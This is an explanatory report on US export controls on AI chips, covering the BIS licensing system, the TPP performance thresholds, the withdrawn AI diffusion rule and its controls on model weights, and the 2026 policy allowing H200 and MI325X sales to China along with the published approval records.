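# Chip export controls as a tool of frontier AI governance in the United States

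## What are chip export controls, and why do they matter for frontier AI?

Chip export controls require companies to get their government's permission before selling certain computer chips abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the specialised processors for training and running artificial intelligence, with China as the main target. Most of these chips come from the Californian company Nvidia. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, buy or rent tens of thousands of them for their processing power, called compute. By deciding which countries may have compute, the US government gains some control over who can build such models. The same rules restrict the machinery for making advanced chips, since a country that can make its own has less need to buy them.

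### The licence and the law behind it

*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the modern system to 1940, when Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment. The current law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives the president broad power to control exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The act has no expiry date. Earlier statutes kept lapsing, and presidents had to use emergency powers to keep the controls in force for nearly all of the 24 years before 2018.

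The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual bill in which Congress sets defence policy and authorises military spending. Because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, members attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own. The Export Control Reform Act became law as part of the NDAA for 2019.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls day to day. It maintains the Commerce Control List, which includes a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control for each item. Exporters use an item's number and destination to determine whether a sale needs an export licence. Advanced AI chips have the number 3A090, and computers that contain them have the number 4A090. BIS can also restrict unlisted goods based on the buyer or intended use, and it publishes an Entity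 List of foreign organisations to which many exports require a licence.

Nvidia has most of its advanced chips made in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss them. BIS covers them through its foreign direct product rules, which extend American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

A licence application goes to BIS, which has nine days to decide it, ask for more information or refer it to other agencies. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it. Each reviewing department has 30 days to make a recommendation, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go through three levels of committee and can end with the president, who, unlike everyone else in the process, has no deadline. According to Fergusson and colleagues, a criminal violation can bring 20 years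 in prison and a fine of $1 million, and the civil penalty is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

For chip export licenses, the standard officials apply matters more than the timetable. Under a presumption of denial, officials reject an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits against stated conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the chip controls, set a presumption of denial for sales of advanced chips to China and case-by-case review for supplying chipmaking items to American or allied companies' plants there. For the latter, officials weighed the level of the technology, the customers and the compliance plans.

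The review policy affects how likely BIS is to approve a license. Even under a presumption of denial, BIS may still approve individual applications, as it confirmed in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Because the review policy is separate from the control list, an administration can open a market without changing the list. BIS did this in January 2026, when it began to review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

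### Why compute is easier to control than the rest of AI

Building a frontier model takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a synthesis of research on compute governance, compared these inputs as points of control and ranked compute first, arguing that it strongly affects what a model can do and that governments can regulate it in practice.

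By 2024 there was strong evidence that frontier AI depends on access to large numbers of chips. The compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The price of computing halved only every two years or so, so developers got most of the increase by buying more chips. They did this because more compute helped produce better models. According to scaling laws, a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. Chips are also needed for inference, the running of finished models, which Amazon's cloud business put at 90% of its AI workload. A country short of chips therefore has trouble serving users as well as building models.

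A large AI computer is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that needs permits and a power connection. Officials can count chips and read their speed off a data sheet, but they can't measure talent this way. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one decides who uses it. While one customer is using a chip, another cannot. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can easily copy a published method. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

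The supply chain also matters because a few companies dominate it. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that export controls were an option because the United States and a few allies were the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs for making them. In December 2026, ABC News reported that there were still only a few companies able to make such chips.

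The paper also argued that governments should act on inputs rather than wait for harmful uses. A finished model is a file that someone can steal, copy and run on a modest number of machines, and no regulator could find every copy, whereas training a model from scratch requires a large, visible cluster.

These properties hold only partly in practice. Detectability applies mostly to clusters, because a single server can be shipped like ordinary freight. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it, but can also choose to rent it out. A Chinese company that uses chips in another country over the internet (known as remote access) has not imported anything, and by 2023 researchers were proposing that cloud providers check their customers' identities to close that gap. Concentration can also erode. In 2023, a Huawei phone was found to contain a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, and observers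 disagreed over whether the controls had sped up China's move towards self-sufficiency or whether it was heading there anyway.

Another limit of export controls is that they mostly leave open how carefully a permitted buyer builds its models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* separated three uses of compute in governance: making AI development visible to governments, allocating capability among actors, and enforcing rules. Export controls mainly serve the second, by determining which countries get chips. The paper listed them among existing policies but declined to call them "wise or effective", and it warned that denying technology broadly could raise international tension and give other countries more reason to make their own chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used compute for visibility by requiring developers to notify the government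 of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the export controls remained.

### How the rules measure a chip

To restrict "advanced" chips BIS needed a number, and the one it uses is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

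added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS stands for the trillions of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. Data sheets count it as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. In effect, one takes the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers processed. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

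TPP multiplies speed by bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster. Halving the bit length typically lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second, so the product stays about the same. The H100, for example, performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 in both cases. When the results differ, BIS uses the highest. It doesn't count the gains from sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros that lets Nvidia advertise double the speed.

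Nvidia's specifications for three chips that matter throughout the dispute over China give these results:

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | about half |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 7.5 times |

Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, scores 4,992. BIS had therefore set its threshold just below the score of a chip that was already two years old when the controls began. A fixed threshold becomes stricter over time, because the best chip below it falls further behind the best chip on the market.

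### October 2022 and October 2023

In 2022, BIS said it was controlling chip sales because the Chinese state might use the chips for nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military decision-making and the surveillance of citizens. It also pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which shares commercial technology with the armed forces and makes it hard for an exporter to know where a chip will end up, so BIS controlled sales to the whole country instead of relying on a list of military buyers. It put the rule into force immediately, and later explained that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stock up.

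Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two tests. It had to score at least 4,800 on a measure calculated in nearly the same way as today's TPP, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second test made some sense for training, in which thousands of chips work on one model and constantly pass each other results. The A100 and the H100 met both tests.

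Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, reducing the speed of the connection between chips to 400 gigabytes per second so that the rule did not cover them. Each chip still calculated as fast as the one it replaced. The A800 scored just above 4,800, like the A100, and the H800 scored more than three times that figure. The H800 was legal to sell in China for about a year, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used it for its language model.

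In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-transfer test, according to the National Law Review, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. Export Compliance Daily quoted BIS's explanation that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. It was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. If a manufacturer split the H100's design into five smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,170, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would keep the H100's performance density of about 19, and the new rule put any chip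 with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92 in the same category as the H100.

BIS created another category for weaker data-centre chips. It covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship some of these chips without a licence if they notified BIS first. Chips for gaming and other consumer uses stayed outside the controls unless their TPP reached 4,800.

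Nvidia redesigned its chips again, and the main result was the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the limit of 2,400, and its performance density of about 2.9 is below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia based the H20 on the H100 but reduced the number of working cores and kept the silicon the same size, about 814 square millimetres, which lowered both total performance and performance per unit of area.

The H20 had about a seventh of the H100's TPP, which made it a poor substitute for training. But the speed of running a finished model often depends on how quickly the chip can get the model's parameters from memory, and neither TPP nor performance density accounts for memory. Nvidia gave the H20 high-bandwidth memory and optimised it for running models. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, which made it harder for Chinese firms to build rival AI chips, but the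 H20 itself remained on sale there into 2025.

The controls also spread geographically. The 2022 rule required licences for China alone, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. That October, it extended the requirement to several more groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also began requiring licences for companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even when they bought chips elsewhere. BIS applied a presumption of approval to most of the newly covered countries, so the licences served mainly to show it where the chips were going. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world.

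## What would the AI diffusion rule have done, and why was it withdrawn?

Until January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had mostly tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips away from countries it distrusted. The AI diffusion rule covered large numbers of chips going almost anywhere. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the rule, gives the reasons. Training the most capable models takes a large cluster of chips, so a large cluster in any country could one day produce a model that helps someone build a chemical weapon or attack a computer network. Chinese companies had also been buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed.

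The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS did not require exporters to comply until 15 May, nearly four months into Donald Trump's second term.

### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export any chip in the H100's category to any country. BIS then made exceptions based on where the buyer was located and where its parent company was headquartered.

Eighteen allies got the widest exception. Ten were EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose them because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion, the movement of chips to forbidden buyers, and because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company from one of these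 countries could keep buying chips without a licence once it signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent outsiders enough compute to train a frontier model.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. That left a middle group of about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, along with most of the EU's other members.

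Each middle-group country, from Iceland to India, had the same ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its ceiling and refuse them afterwards. A country could import about 50,000 H100s over the three years, at about 15,800 TPP each, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at 36,000 TPP each. A government could get up to twice as much by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips, but in July 2025 the list of countries that had done so, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), was still empty.

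Small orders would not have needed a licence. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, if it certified that it was within the limit and the exporter passed the certificate to BIS. These chips would not have counted towards the national ceiling, because BIS planned to count only the chips it had licensed. Thirty front companies, each buying its full allowance, could therefore have collected about 51,000 H100s in a year. BIS tried to limit this risk by excluding sales through distributors and any buyer with a parent company in an embargoed country.

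### Trusted data centre operators

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", an operator whose security and ownership BIS had checked in advance.

Companies from the United States and the allied countries could apply for universal status, a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In exchange, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country elsewhere. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group, with a maximum of 70,000 in any one country there. It could therefore have installed more chips in Malaysia,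 for example, than the national ceiling allowed for all ordinary licence applicants there combined.

Companies from the middle group could apply for national status if their government had an arrangement with Washington. Each company with this status had a separate limit in each country, which rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set these limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

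| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National ceiling, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National ceiling with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Operator with national status, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Operator with national status, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Operator with national status, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

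The odd-looking TPP limits for national operators all correspond to round numbers of chips. Dividing them by 15,825, almost exactly the TPP of an H100, gives 40,000, 60,000, 80,000, 100,000 and so on up to 320,000. Officials seem to have decided how many H100s an operator should have and then converted that number into TPP.

### The first controls on model weights

Until then, BIS had controlled chips and the equipment to make them. The diffusion rule added model weights, the numbers a model learns from its data during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and can remove its safeguards more easily than someone who can only send it questions.

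The control applied to models that had unpublished weights and were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order. BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities and said it would consider better measures if any appeared. It did not control models below the threshold because companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Officials expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

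The rule allowed companies to send controlled weights to allied countries without a licence. For other destinations, BIS set a presumption of denial for licence applications, reasoning that a single theft could be irreversible. A terrorist group that obtained the file would permanently have the model's full abilities and could pass on copies. Companies from the allied group could still store weights in a middle-group country if the facility met certain security standards. BIS also extended its foreign direct product rules to weights, so a model trained in Europe or Asia on controlled American chips would come under American export law.

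The rule made two large exemptions. Published, or "open-weight", models needed no licence. At the time BIS knew of none trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the moment. Closed models were also exempt if they were less capable than the best open-weight model, since nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download. The effective threshold would therefore have risen with each stronger open release, and if open-weight developers had caught up with the closed ones, the control would no longer have applied to any model.

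BIS also did not restrict access to models over the internet. A customer in Brazil or Kenya could keep using the most advanced American models through an app while the weights stayed on a secure server elsewhere.

### What the rule could have done for AI safety

The diffusion rule would have limited who could have compute, set security conditions for the data centres of those who held very large amounts of it, and given the government information about where much of that compute was. BIS gave safety as a purpose, writing that spreading the technology in stages would allow "the development of safety mitigations" before the strongest model weights and largest clusters reached the rest of the world.

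The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets out the conditions for validated operators. Operators had to meet the strict standard that the US government uses for its own sensitive cloud services, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to vet anyone who could enter unescorted and run a programme to detect insider threats.

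They also had to keep frontier model weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those machines. If a connection was fast enough for a thief to copy the weights in six months or less, the operator could use it only to offer a narrow service, such as answering queries. These measures would help against any thief, whether a Chinese intelligence agency, a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee.

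Operators would have told BIS every February and August how many advanced chips they had at each facility. With the 2023 executive order revoked, these reports would have been one of the few ways left for officials to learn where someone could carry out a large training run.

The rule also limited where frontier training could happen. Without permission from BIS, a validated operator could not train a model above the weights threshold outside the allied group, or rent its machines to a company from outside the group for that purpose. The national ceilings were less restrictive. A middle-group country could have trained a model at the threshold by putting its entire allowance of 50,000 H100s into one data centre. At 40% of their advertised 16-bit speed, those chips would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. BIS was relying on frontier training to outgrow these ceilings,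 and it expected developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade.

If the rule had worked as planned, frontier training would have stayed in about 20 countries, most of them close American allies. A future agreement on how to develop frontier models safely would have needed relatively few governments. But none of the rule's conditions required developers to test models for dangerous abilities or to show that they could keep them under human control. The rule placed hardly any new duties on American companies training at home. Its safety benefits concerned theft, location and timing, and all are hypothetical because BIS never put the rule into practice.

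### The objections

Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes considerable pushback from American AI companies and allied governments, who argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation.

On commercial grounds, the companies argued that customers who could not count on American chips would look for other suppliers. A government planning a data centre wants to be able to expand it for years, but BIS had published no ceilings for after 2027. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made this argument in February 2025. He had few objections to the security standards but wanted the Trump administration to drop the numerical limits on middle-group countries because he thought the limits would push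 those countries towards China.

The strength of this argument depends on whether buyers had an alternative. If Huawei could supply good chips in large numbers, a ceiling on American exports would have led some buyers to switch to Huawei. If it could not, most countries would have accepted the security conditions to get Nvidia's chips. The ceiling mattered to governments that wanted to host some of the world's largest clusters, above all in the Gulf, but would have made no difference to a country buying a few thousand chips a year. BIS had designed the operator scheme for those large clusters.

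Allied governments objected to the ranking itself. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission complained that the rule treated some EU members differently from others, and argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division was awkward in a single market because a company could buy chips freely for a data centre in Germany, while chips for a data centre across the border in Poland, a NATO ally, were capped.

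BIS had answered some of these complaints in advance. Officials argued that chips could be diverted from any country, even an ally with good export controls, and that a worldwide licence requirement let them attach conditions to low-risk sales instead of refusing them. They conceded that foreign companies needed large quantities of chips if the world was to get the full benefit of AI, and that American developers might need to build clusters abroad to stay ahead. They included the exceptions and the operator scheme to allow for both.

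Some of the rule's supporters wanted it to be stricter. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, backed it in April 2025 but asked BIS to lower the limit on small orders, which it saw as an opening for smugglers. It also wanted to let middle-group countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with Washington.

The Trump administration sided with the critics. According to the National Law Review, it said it withdrew the rule to avoid "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and strain on diplomatic relations. It objected to the worldwide system and its ranking of countries, not to chip controls as such, and that same day it issued guidance aimed at China.

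### The withdrawal of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The department planned to issue a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule later.

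BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists:

- A document on China's own advanced chips applied a rule called General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in goods when they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, export law in connection with them. BIS suspected that Huawei's Ascend chips were such goods, because their makers had probably used American technology without a licence.
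- A policy statement dealt with the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. It covered the possible penalties for those who allow this, according to Snyder (2025), in *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*.
- Guidance for industry described how companies could keep diverted chips out of their supply chains.

The Huawei document caused the most trouble. BIS first announced in a press release that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American law, which would have made Huawei's customers inside China lawbreakers. Within three days, BIS issued an updated press release with a milder warning about the risks of using the chips.

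Because a press release cannot repeal a regulation, the diffusion rule, in force since January, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and exporters had to rely on a promise of non-enforcement. The government's 2025 regulatory agenda did contain an entry called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which appears in the Federal Register's record of *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). But Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out that the administration had not said when a replacement would come or what it would contain. In August 2026, the conditions for validated operators, including windowless server rooms, were still in the regulations.

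The earlier chip controls remained in force throughout. The administration negotiated individually with governments that wanted more than these controls allowed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) traces one such arrangement to an AI cooperation framework that the United States and the Emirates signed the same month the rule was withdrawn.

### The formal rescission of November 2026

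By August 2026 the administration was working on a narrower rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called it a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" and reported that officials might share it with industry as early as September.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after announcing the rescission. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about overseas data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement and confirmed that it had never enforced the diffusion rule. It also removed the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore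 no longer has an export control specifically for the weights of frontier models.

BIS replaced the worldwide system with licence requirements for particular countries. It restored the requirements that had applied to several groups of countries before 2025 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considered the risk of diversion unusually high. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. The requirements do not cover Poland or Switzerland, each of which would have had a ceiling under the diffusion rule.

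BIS kept two parts of the old rule. One is an exception for companies that need controlled chips to develop or manufacture such products. The other is the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which no longer depends on the buyer's country. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

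## Which AI chips may be sold to China, and on what terms?

American companies may apply to sell China AI chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which first shipped in 2024. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remain off limits. BIS set this limit in January 2026. In the previous nine months, the Trump administration had stopped sales of a much weaker chip, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then decided to allow a stronger one.

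### The H20, April to August 2025

At the start of 2025 Nvidia could still sell the H20, which fell just below BIS's limits, in China without a licence. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it now needed one. BIS could do this without changing its thresholds because it can require a licence for a named product by writing to a single company. It said that Chinese buyers might use H20s in a supercomputer. The government imposed a similar requirement on Nvidia's rival AMD for its MI308 chip. Customers elsewhere had little use for the H20 because they could buy faster chips, so Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

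In mid-July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers on American technology. In August, Trump said he had asked for 20% of Nvidia's revenue from the chip and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for the MI308. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more of the revenue but the government had published no regulation requiring it.

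There was very little revenue to share. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 decision

Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. He said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to ABC News. On 8 December, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months for this permission, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

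The H200 is a far bigger concession than the H20. It calculates as fast as the H100, which BIS had kept out of China since 2022, and has more and faster memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20. In April, officials had worried about H20s in a Chinese supercomputer, but by December they were prepared to license a chip that could do the same work with about a seventh as many units.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in an agency press release that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. The first point is partly reasonable, since Nvidia had moved on to the newer Blackwell chips. But Chinese developers were still short of chips as good as the H200, and they cared less about its age than about how it compared with the other chips they could get.

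### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It left the licence requirement alone and changed how officials judge applications, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, had not counted towards the 2023 thresholds. The manufacturers' specifications show where the new limits fall:

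| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently chose 21,000 to let in the MI325X, which it names in the rule beside the H200, with almost nothing to spare.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that shipments from other countries and transfers between companies inside China still face a presumption of denial. Sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad face the same presumption. Alibaba could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, but BIS would presumptively deny it the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

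An applicant must certify that it meets a list of conditions, several of which protect American customers. It must show that sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

The exporter must also stay under a volume cap. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS counts American sales from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s at home since 2024, for example, it could send up to a million to China. The cap rules out a chip made only for China, as the H800 was, because such a chip has no American sales. But the cap grows with every American sale, applies to each product separately, and doesn't depend on how much compute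 China already has.

Before export, every shipment must go through an independent laboratory in the United States that is headquartered there and has no stake in the deal. The laboratory confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory and connection speeds are no higher than the application states, and it may test a sample of its own choosing. This guards against an exporter passing off a faster chip as an H200, but does not control what the buyer does with the chip.

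Other conditions deal with the buyer:

- The chips may not be for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No company on BIS's Entity List may take part in the sale.
- The buyer must have procedures for checking its own customers, so that barred users cannot reach the chips over the internet. The exporter sends BIS a description of these procedures and of the site's physical security.
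- The exporter must list the intended cloud customers who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent companies are.
- A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to any user whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes many of its models. Read literally, the condition on weights could stop it from releasing the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s. BIS didn't discuss open-weight releases when it explained the rule, and it may not have intended to restrict them.

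Most of these conditions depend on a Chinese buyer describing itself accurately to an American seller that wants the sale. BIS said it would routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but it did not commit to inspecting the chips after they arrived. None of the conditions concerns the safety of the models a buyer trains.

The 2026 rule's case-by-case policy also requires officials to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones and trust that the chips stay with the civilian buyers. BIS had rejected that distinction in 2022, when it cited military-civil fusion as a reason to control sales to the whole of China.

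### Can the government charge for a licence?

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it depended on the value of the cargo, not on the services the port provided. A 15% share of H20 revenue looks vulnerable for the same reason, since it is unrelated to the cost of handling an application. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 separately prohibits fees for submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

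The government could defend the payments as voluntary, although a company that cannot sell without a licence has little freedom to refuse. It could also argue that H20s went directly from factories in Asia to buyers in China, so nobody exported them from an American state. That might answer the constitutional objection, but it would not overcome the statutory ban on fees. The question was unlikely to reach a court because the companies best placed to sue, Nvidia and AMD, wanted the licences.

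For the H200, the administration collected its share through a tariff instead. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the administration raised tariffs on chips covered by the same performance thresholds alongside the new licensing policy. To sell an H200 to China, Nvidia has to bring it from Taiwan into the United States, pay a 25% import tariff, have the laboratory test the shipment, and then export it. Nvidia can't avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, because BIS would presumptively deny a licence for that route.

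This is a stronger legal position. A 1962 trade law lets the president impose tariffs on imports for reasons of national security, and a tariff is not formally a licence fee. However, the chips enter the country only because the licensing rule sends them there, and they leave soon afterwards. A court that looked at the effect of the arrangement could still find that it taxes exports. The government also loses one of its earlier arguments, since an H200 that leaves from an American port is plainly an export from a state. Importers can usually reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export, so the tariff raises money from these sales only if the government withholds the refund.

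Apart from the legal questions, charging for licences gives the government a financial reason to approve them. BIS is supposed to decide whether a sale is safe, and a 25% payment does not make it safer.

### What BIS approved

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's records of the China sales. The records show that companies applied to sell China 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

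EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

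The four AMD approvals total 300,000 chips, which appears to leave 579,868 for Nvidia. More than half of the Nvidia chips were therefore for buyers not listed in this table.

Officials seem to have capped each application at 75,000 chips, judging by how often that figure comes up. Nvidia had asked in December 2025 to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. ByteDance and Tencent each reached 150,000 by combining an Nvidia approval with an AMD approval issued to a subsidiary.

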